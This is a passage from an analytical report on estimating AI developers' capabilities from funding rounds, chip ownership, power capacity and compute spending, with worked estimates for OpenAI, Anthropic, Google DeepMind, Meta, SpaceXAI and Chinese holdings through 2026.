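Many other large rounds go to companies that are not trying to build frontier models. Huxiu's list of the largest rounds in the third quarter of 2026 includes $5 billion for Databricks, which mainly sells data software, $3.9 billion for the data-centre company Crusoe and $3 billion for the Boring Company, which digs tunnels. The French developer Mistral, which does train general-purpose models, raised about $3.5 billion.

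Stanford HAI breaks down its private investment total by purpose, but its closest category combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. That category received $143.2 billion in 2025, and Stanford HAI warns against reading the figure as a precise measure of any one of the four.

### Revenue, research spending and compute spending

Revenue depends on what customers will pay for, so it is harder to inflate with hopes about the future. The latest annualised figures in the AI Index (typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) are $25 billion for OpenAI, $19 billion for Anthropic, $428 million for SpaceXAI, $400 million for Mistral and $53 million for the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI and Anthropic are far ahead on this measure, which fits most other evidence.

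Revenue is less helpful among companies that earn less. SpaceXAI and Mistral earned about the same, but only SpaceXAI is among the five developers with the most computing power. A company can also earn a lot by building products on other developers' models, and a developer that gives its models away may earn little.

Research spending bears more directly on who will have the best model next year, because it pays for the researchers and experiments that produce one. The largest companies rarely publish it in a useful form. Google and Meta report research spending for the whole company, which combines AI with phones, headsets and other work.

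Compute spending is probably the best of the three, since computing power is the main thing a developer has to buy to train a model. Stanford HAI divides it into research and inference where the evidence allows. Research spending is a guide to future models, while inference spending mostly reflects how many people use the current ones. But how much computing power a dollar buys depends on the chips and the contract, and the measure works badly for Google, which owns most of its chips rather than renting them.

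Most of these numbers come from leaks or company announcements because private companies in the United States do not have to publish their accounts. Stanford HAI took its revenue estimates from company statements and press reports, and advises readers to treat them as directional. Companies tend to announce revenue when it is flattering, and few announce losses.

Developers have to disclose more when they list on a stock market, as MiniMax and Z.ai did. SpaceXAI's parent company listed in June 2026, but its accounts also cover rockets and satellites. OpenAI has raised the most money of any developer. Huxiu reports that it has postponed its listing until 2027, so its finances will remain partly hidden for now.

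### What funding data can show

Funding data are published quickly. KPMG released its figures for the first quarter of 2026 on 15 April, about two weeks after the quarter ended. Epoch AI's compute estimates take months longer.

Investment totals also show which organisations can afford chips. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to Huxiu, another $65 billion in May. That spring it agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for computing power. Anyone following the funding rounds could have seen, months before estimates of its capacity appeared, that Anthropic was about to buy much more compute.

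Funding totals are better for ruling out companies as holders of frontier AI capability than for identifying which ones have it. A start-up with little revenue cannot spend more than it has raised or borrowed. If it had $5 billion, the whole sum would cover only about four months of Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI at the maximum price.

Investment totals fail as a measure when a developer has a wealthy owner. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, while its founder's hedge fund was funding the company. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round in mid-2026 (Dina, 2026, *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*). Until then, a list of AI funding rounds would have omitted DeepSeek.

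## Who makes and owns AI chips

Chip holdings are better evidence than funding of who can train advanced models. But large buyers rarely disclose their holdings, and chipmakers rarely publish exact sales figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) is probably the most detailed public estimate. The researchers estimated how many chips each maker had sold, converted the totals into a common unit and divided them among the buyers.

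### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates how many chips Nvidia and AMD have sold from the revenue in their earnings reports. It splits that revenue between chip models and divides each model's share by an average price, which is itself estimated from press reports and analysts. If a chip brought in $30 billion at an average price of $30,000, the company sold a million of them. If the average price was $27,000, it sold 1.11 million, so an error in the price leads to a similar percentage error in the count.

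Google's TPUs had no market price because until recently Google rented them out rather than selling them. Epoch AI therefore estimates the price of a TPU by adding a profit margin for Broadcom to the estimated cost of the parts, then divides Google's spending by that price to estimate the number of chips. For Amazon's Trainium2 it relies mainly on a figure Amazon disclosed, and for Huawei's chips on analysts' estimates.

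An estimate of total computing power can be far off even when the estimated number of chips is nearly right. When Epoch AI revised its TPU model, its estimate of the number of chips rose by only about 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%, because the researchers thought Google had switched to more powerful TPUs sooner than they had previously assumed.

### One unit for every chip

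The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100. If an owner has *nᵢ* chips of type *i*, each with peak speed *rᵢ*, then its holdings are

H100e = Σ *nᵢ* × (*rᵢ* / *r*_H100).

Peak speed here means the most 8-bit operations a chip can do per second. Eight-bit numbers are less precise than the numbers used in most scientific computing, but they are quicker to process and precise enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

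### Dividing the chips among owners

The hardest part is working out how much each of Nvidia's customers buys. The company tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers (a little over half from the top five in the quarter ending January 2026), but does not give each one's share. Epoch AI takes those shares from financial analysts and the research firm Omdia. Through 2024 they are about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

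The researchers then check the shares against capital spending, which the buyers do publish. If Meta had still bought 11% of Nvidia's output in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That seems unlikely during an AI building programme, so they raise Meta's share to about 13%. The check works much less well for Amazon, whose capital spending also covers warehouses, and for Google, which spends heavily on TPUs.

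Large buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers account for a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, a dollar buys them

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, that is 3% to 6% more chips.

For smaller owners, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate chip counts from data centres instead of sales. It counts SpaceXAI's chips from the capacity of the company's two Memphis data centres. For CoreWeave, it divides the company's reported electrical power by the power each chip needs. At typical rental prices, that many chips would have earned CoreWeave about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion it actually earned. This is reassuring, but the check covers only a small part of the world's chips.

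Because most inputs are uncertain, the researchers run the calculation many times with different plausible values. They report the median result and a range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

### Who owned what at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which nearly 4 million (range 3.1 million to 4.5 million) was in TPUs.

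| Owner | Compute (H100e) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | about 14 million | 71% |
| of which Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | about 4% |
| SpaceXAI | about 550,000 | about 3% |

These shares set an upper limit on the effective number of chip owners, the measure used to show how few companies dominate the British AI sector. That number would be at most 8.7, even if the other four hyperscalers had equal shares.

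The 71% may be slightly too low. The day after publishing it, Epoch AI corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 5%. If the 71% used the old total, the correct figure is closer to 75%.

A bigger problem is that the ownership estimates go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held through 2026, the chips sold that year would have about 1.5 times the computing power of all chips sold before then. The ownership estimates for the end of 2025 would then cover only about 40% of the compute sold by the end of 2026.

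The rule that Google owns every TPU is also out of date. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI expected about 600,000 chips to arrive during 2026, or 10% to 20% of that year's TPU production. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Oracle, OpenAI and Meta had become TPU customers by November 2026. Some customers rent and others buy, so a count for 2026 will have to separate rented chips from purchased ones.

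### Where peak speed misleads

A chip reaches its peak speed only when data arrive fast enough to keep it busy. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the cost of inference with separate limits for arithmetic, memory, and the network that connects the chips.

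Nvidia's H100 and H200 show how much this can matter. They have the same peak speed, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the H200 can read its memory 43% faster. Now compare one company that owns 120,000 H100s with another that owns 100,000 H200s:

| | 120,000 H100s | 100,000 H200s |
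|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (H100e) | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 9,600 | 14,100 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 402,000 | 480,000 |

The company with the H100s has 20% more computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), but the other company has 19% more memory bandwidth and could probably serve more users with a large model.

A chip's output also depends on its software. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 have similar peak speeds. In the tests behind SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, both chips ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best software available for each. When every user received 75 tokens (word fragments) per second, the B200 produced 255 tokens per second and the MI355X produced 91. The B300, Nvidia's successor to the B200, produced 3% less than the B200 at that speed but more at 100 tokens per second per user, so the ranking of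 the two Nvidia chips depended on how fast each user was served.

Numerical precision is another complication. The B200 can also do fast 4-bit arithmetic, which suits some inference, but H100e ignores that ability.

Epoch AI has started to publish a different measure for inference, which includes memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Inference Performance Index*). The choice of measure makes a large difference to the growth rate. Li reports in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

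H100e is still a reasonable guide to who could train a large model because, as Epoch AI points out, arithmetic usually limits training more than memory does. It is a worse guide to who could run one for millions of customers.

### Chips that are missing or in the wrong place

Many purchased chips are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The server then has to reach the buyer, who has to install it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, but only about 16 million would have been in operation if it took three months to get a chip running. SpaceXAI's total is mostly unaffected because it comes from working data centres, so comparing it with Microsoft's or Meta's slightly overstates the larger companies' relative capacity.

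Epoch AI's estimates also leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, because those programmes are much smaller than Google's and Amazon's. Meta has nonetheless deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips. The estimates group about a quarter of Nvidia's compute under "other" owners. Most of it probably belongs to neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. Some of it is in what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Governments promote these projects, but companies mostly own them.

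Ownership can be unclear even when the chips are easy to find. SpaceXAI shares ownership of its Colossus 2 data centre with outside investors, but Epoch AI assigns the whole site to SpaceXAI for simplicity. That is sensible for a study of who controls computing power, but would be wrong in a company's accounts.

A chip's owner may be based in a different country from the chip or the company using it. American hyperscalers have data centres in many countries, and Chinese companies can legally rent American chips abroad. Oracle's cloud customers include ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and it reportedly serves its Chinese customers from outside China. Epoch AI counts those chips as American.

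Epoch AI has separately estimated where chips end up, using customs records and domestic production. Its *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The US share is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, since it measures where chips are rather than who owns them.

### How much compute China has

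China's holdings are the most uncertain of any major country's, partly because much of the trade is illegal. The official total covers Chinese chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that American rules allowed into the country. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese buyers as a group because it has found little sign of sales abroad. It also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, which may overstate Huawei's sales.

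Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips went to China legally in 2024, against 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Yet Epoch AI puts all of Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 at only about 400,000 H100e, mainly because many of the chips were H20s. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes the H20 as a downgraded chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. Its arithmetic is much slower than the H100's, but its memory is faster. For inference, the chip count therefore overstates the capacity China bought, and the H100e figure understates it.

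Smuggling adds much more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, in indictments and press investigations, that nearly 300,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Much smuggling goes undetected, so the researchers put the true figure between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to China's official holdings raises its share of the world's compute from just over 5% to about 8% or 9%. The full range gives a share of about 7% to 13%.

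Trade data also point to large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries often record the same trade differently, so such gaps don't always indicate smuggling, but this one is unusually wide. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of all the AI compute China had by the end of 2025. The two estimates cover different periods, and CNAS expected the smuggled share to grow after the United States restricted H20 sales in April 2025.

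Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power in official figures. If the median smuggling estimate is right, however, Nvidia chips still provide about half of the country's total.

The same secrecy limits surveys of data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify. One large, well-documented site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

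By nearly every estimate, China has far less compute than the United States. The uncertainty in these estimates matters more for judging Chinese developers, because a few hundred thousand extra H100e would make little difference to Google but could supply a whole Chinese laboratory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without a "know your customer" scheme, which would require suppliers to check who their customers are.

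### The suppliers above the owners

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest. All three depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their processors.

An advanced AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Chipmakers then combine the processor and memory in a single package. According to Epoch AI, a single piece of processor silicon cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so chipmakers place several pieces side by side on a layer of wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two processors and eight stacks of memory in this way.

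A shortage at any of these stages limits every chip designer. If packaging plants can handle a million chips a quarter, extra processors and memory will not raise output. Epoch AI tracks these limits by estimating the supply of TSMC wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and calculating how much of each goes into AI chips. IFP notes that older and newer chips compete for the same supplies, so an extra H200 for one customer may mean fewer new chips for another.

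A company that trains no leading model can limit the companies that do. TSMC influences how fast OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can expand by deciding how much capacity to build and which orders to fill first. Even Google, which designs its own chips, has reportedly had to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips because it could not get enough TPUs. Nvidia, whose own Nemotron models are not among the leaders, uses its position more deliberately. It invests in neoclouds and supports them in other ways so that a few hyperscalers do not dominate the market for its chips, and its choices influence who has computing power to rent out.

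Huawei, a chip designer, has lost access to these suppliers. TSMC once made some of its chips, but US export controls now limit both Huawei's manufacturing and its memory supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

Some frontier developers are designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. OpenAI has developed one with Broadcom, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports OpenAI's claim that the chip does up to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as Nvidia's flagship. A successful chip would give OpenAI more bargaining power with Nvidia, but OpenAI would still have to compete with Nvidia and Google for manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory.

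## How much computing power each developer can use

Ownership figures leave out most of the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic can use, since both rent nearly all of it. The figures overstate what Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs can use. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their laboratories share it with the recommendation systems that choose advertisements and posts and, at Google, with cloud customers.

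Epoch AI therefore estimates chip use separately from ownership. Its estimates of use count all operational chips available to a developer, including idle ones, because it does not try to estimate how busy they are.

### Estimates for December 2025

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's figures for electrical power |
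| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | The size of its Memphis data centres |

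The intervals support only some of the rankings in this table. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank, and Anthropic's lead over Meta is also doubtful. But two 90% intervals can overlap even when one developer is very probably ahead, because the order reverses only if one estimate is much too high or the other much too low. A rough calculation, which treats the errors as independent and symmetrical in percentage terms, puts the probability that OpenAI had more compute at about 60% compared with DeepMind, 90% compared with Anthropic and 95% compared with Meta's laboratory.

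Epoch AI is more confident about Anthropic, which it considers almost certainly well behind OpenAI, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025 and spent more than twice as much on cloud computing. SpaceXAI was probably fifth. The methodology behind the estimates gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e, because it allows for a one-in-three chance that more of the Colossus 2 data centre was running by the end of December.

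The five developers' medians total about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million probably in operation worldwide. If chips took six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have had close to half of them, after a similar reduction in Google's and Meta's working chips. Epoch AI suggests that much of the rest went to smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

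That share is probably rising. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadrupled every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years.

### Dividing Google's and Meta's chips

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta have the widest intervals because neither parent company publishes how much compute its laboratory gets. For Google, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that the company owned and assumes that 69% of it was running, which leaves 3.4 million. DeepMind's share of that is

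*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*,

where *c* is the fraction of Google's AI compute that goes to its cloud business, *a* is DeepMind's share of the cloud part and *b* is its share of the rest. Alphabet's finance chief has put *c* at about half. DeepMind gets some of the cloud part because Google Cloud also runs the Gemini models for business customers. With *a* at 35% and *b* at 57%, DeepMind's share is 46%, or 1.58 million H100e.

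Both *a* and *b* are largely guesswork. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of shared costs in 2025, mostly for AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of research spending. DeepMind also pays less for each unit of compute, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. But Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and also needs many chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the even split between cloud and everything else, since training and running Gemini for consumers could together use up the whole non-cloud half.

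Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.7 million was running. Epoch AI attributes 52% of that to Meta Superintelligence Labs, plus about 90,000 H100e of rented compute. The lab's share could be as low as 33% or as high as 81%.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would support its core business, but its AI laboratory could still have received most of the AI spending. Capital spending also pays for things other than AI. Suppose that 70% of capital spending went on AI and that the core business accounted for 51% of the total. If the core business took all the non-AI spending, which was 30% of the total, its AI spending was only 21% of the total, or 30% of all AI spending. The laboratory could then have had the other 70% of AI spending.

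### From gigawatts to chips

Epoch AI can start its estimate of OpenAI's computing power from electrical capacity. OpenAI published figures of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

The researchers correct OpenAI's figures before using them. OpenAI seems to round to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so each figure could be wrong by 50 megawatts, which is a small share of the 2025 figure but a quarter of the 2023 one. The researchers think there is a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the power available to the computing equipment. If it meant the whole building, including cooling, they divide by between 1.1 and 1.7 to get the equipment's share. They also allow for OpenAI's figure being slightly too low, and arrive at 1,950 megawatts.

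Next they work out which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so they assume that the chips it added each year matched the mix Nvidia had recently been selling. The mix matters because newer chips do more work per watt:

| Chip | Power per chip, with its share of the server and other equipment | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
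| H100 | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | about 690 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | about 1,210 |

By the end of 2025 OpenAI probably had about 1.5 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip. The two generations used about the same amount of electricity, but the Blackwell chips supplied 63% of the computing power. This mix averages 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,950 megawatts would run about 1.84 million H100e. The full model gives a lower figure, 1.74 million, partly because it includes some older and less efficient A100s.

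OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in each of the two years, but its computing power roughly quadrupled, so a comparison in gigawatts would understate its growth.

### From dollars to chips

Epoch AI has no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it uses spending. According to The Information, Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. These are totals for whole years, and the estimate needs the rate of spending on one day, 31 December 2024. If spending grew smoothly at a continuous rate *g*, and the total for 2024 was *S*, the rate at the end of that year was

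*r* = *Sg* / (1 − e^(−*g*)).

Growth from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion makes *g* almost exactly 1, so *r* is about $4 billion a year. The researchers think growth was probably faster later in 2025, which would make the rate at the start of the year lower, so they estimate $3.58 billion.

They then divide by the price of renting one H100e for a year. At $1.95 an hour for 8,760 hours, the result is

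$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e.

The hourly price is the least certain part of this estimate. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that, because it had longer contracts and used cheaper Amazon and Google chips. The estimate would be about 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour and about 163,000 at $2.50. The 90% interval, which also includes uncertainty about spending, is 145,000 to 298,000.

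### Checking power against spending

OpenAI is the best test of the two methods, since both its power and its reported spending are available for two years.

| OpenAI's compute (H100e) | Estimate from power | Estimate from spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

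The 2025 estimates differ by only 6%, which is encouraging because one depends on the chips' power consumption and the other on rental prices. For 2024, however, the spending estimate is 32% higher than the power estimate. The close match in 2025 may therefore be partly luck, and an error of a third would not be surprising when only one kind of evidence is available for a developer. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, whereas the spending estimate requires converting annual totals into a rate on a particular day.

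The figures for Anthropic in 2025 are less consistent. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. OpenAI also had an interest in how investors saw Anthropic, although it would have had little reason to exaggerate a rival's capacity if it wanted to look dominant.

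Epoch AI uses the 1.4-gigawatt figure with a wide margin for error. It can partly check the resulting estimate against data centres, because two Amazon campuses that seem to serve Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

The change of method also affects Anthropic's apparent growth. Its compute seems to have risen almost sixfold in 2025, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100e, but the first figure is estimated from spending and the second from power. If the spending-based estimate overstated Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024, as it seems to have done for OpenAI, the true growth was even faster.

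### Experiments, final runs and inference

A developer divides its compute between research and development (R&D) and inference. R&D includes running experiments, generating artificial training data, training models that the developer never releases, and carrying out the final training runs that produce its named models.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, roughly three-quarters of its reported cloud spending. In 2025, as its products reached around a billion users, it split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. At that split, it would have had the equivalent of about 870,000 Nvidia H100 chips for each at the end of the year.

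The stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai, which showed that most research compute goes on experiments, also allow a comparison with OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated the share that each company spent on final runs:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
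| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The filings do not give the cost of the final runs of MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates it from the FLOP used to train each model:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, can do 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP on H800s would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 15% utilisation, it would cost $37 million.

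These shares are imprecise. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute went to one video model, whose training compute Epoch AI had to estimate within a wide range. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, which is a little too low because the R&D total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's filing covers only compute it bought from other companies, not hardware it owned, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The figures are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

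Companies behind the frontier may spend proportionately less on experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works, but three companies are too few to tell. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, because one video model can move it by ten percentage points.

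Comparing spending on final training runs can make a follower look closer to the frontier than it is. In the table, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on total R&D compute. MiniMax could pay for a respectable model, but it could afford to test far fewer ideas than OpenAI for the next one.

R&D compute affects future capability most directly, although inference earns some of the money that pays for it. Anthropic may have been closer to OpenAI in R&D compute than the December 2025 totals suggest. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of this spending went to serving customers. If two-thirds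 of Anthropic's compute was already going to R&D at the end of 2025, the company had nearly 800,000 H100e for research, compared with OpenAI's 870,000.

The boundary between research and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs its model many times during training, so part of what counts as training is technically inference. Researchers also use AI agents to write code and run experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what customers would pay for it, has recently been doubling about every month. This work involves running a finished model, as serving customers does, but it contributes to the next model.

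A developer can also move chips between research and serving customers. If it expects a breakthrough, it could restrict customers' use for a few months and give the chips to its researchers. Its total compute is therefore roughly the most it could devote to research, and its R&D share is the fraction it currently devotes.

### Models on other companies' servers

These totals may leave out the servers that cloud companies use to host a developer's models. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded 20% of the revenue from its models that Microsoft hosted and did not pay for the servers, so its power figures and cloud bills probably exclude them. Counting those servers could raise the December 2025 estimate for OpenAI to nearly 2.2 million H100e.

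Anthropic, by contrast, records all the revenue from Claude models sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, pays for the compute, and gives the cloud companies a share of the revenue. Epoch AI therefore leaves this compute in Anthropic's total. In May 2026 Epoch thought hosted models might add roughly a quarter to Anthropic's compute, but its September methodology puts them at about a tenth of the total.

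The lower figure comes from payments to the cloud companies, which were reportedly $360 million in 2025. If those companies received between 20% and 40% of sales, total sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of the revenue from running Claude. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research, so the hosted models used a much smaller share of the total.

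The comparison slightly understates OpenAI's lead over Anthropic because it excludes Microsoft's servers, but including them would add only to OpenAI's capacity to serve customers. OpenAI's stake in that computing power has also shrunk, because it stopped receiving a share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts after a renegotiation in April 2026.

### Colossus and the rush of 2026

A single contract can now change the ranking of developers by computing power within weeks. In May 2026, a deal with SpaceX gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (about 280,000 H100e), and part of Colossus 2. 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that the contract runs until May 2029 and that either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

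Colossus 1 alone equalled almost half the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, and would have increased Anthropic's by about a quarter.

SpaceXAI nevertheless gained compute overall, because SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 quickly. By mid-2026 the two sites had about 1.4 million H100e, which left SpaceXAI with perhaps 1.1 million, or less if Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 was large. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google, a competitor that already owns more AI compute than any other company, for $920 million a month from October.

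Deals like these make spending a poor guide to compute in 2026. Google's 110,000 chips are probably Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, so it is paying around $4.50 per H100e-hour. At the $1.95 per H100e-hour used for Anthropic in 2024, the same rent would imply about 650,000 H100e, more than twice the real amount.

Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing more slowly, at about threefold a year.

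About $5 billion of Anthropic's spending that quarter went on short-term compute, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that this compute cost much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. At $1.95 an hour, the quarter's total compute and infrastructure spending would buy about 2.3 million H100e. If the short-term compute cost twice as much as the rest, the figure would be about 1.7 million. Newer chips may have lowered the price of the long-term compute, which would raise the estimate.

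Company filings are of limited help because the largest deals are often the hardest to see in them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus gives the monthly price of its contract with Anthropic, but Google and Amazon include their much larger arrangements with Anthropic only within bigger totals in their filings.

Contracts for future capacity are also easy to mistake for compute in use. By September 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts, about ten times what it probably had at the end of 2025, and OpenAI was planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030. Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from $517 billion in September to about $895 billion in its later filing, which covers purchases and leases generally. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also intends to set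 up its own data centres, so it may soon no longer be true that it rents nearly all its compute.

None of this capacity can train a model until the building has power and working chips. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, but large projects are running late. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both developers have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to use in the meantime. A 30-megawatt site full of Blackwell chips would provide about 36,000 H100e, or 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

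## Counting notable models and estimating their training compute

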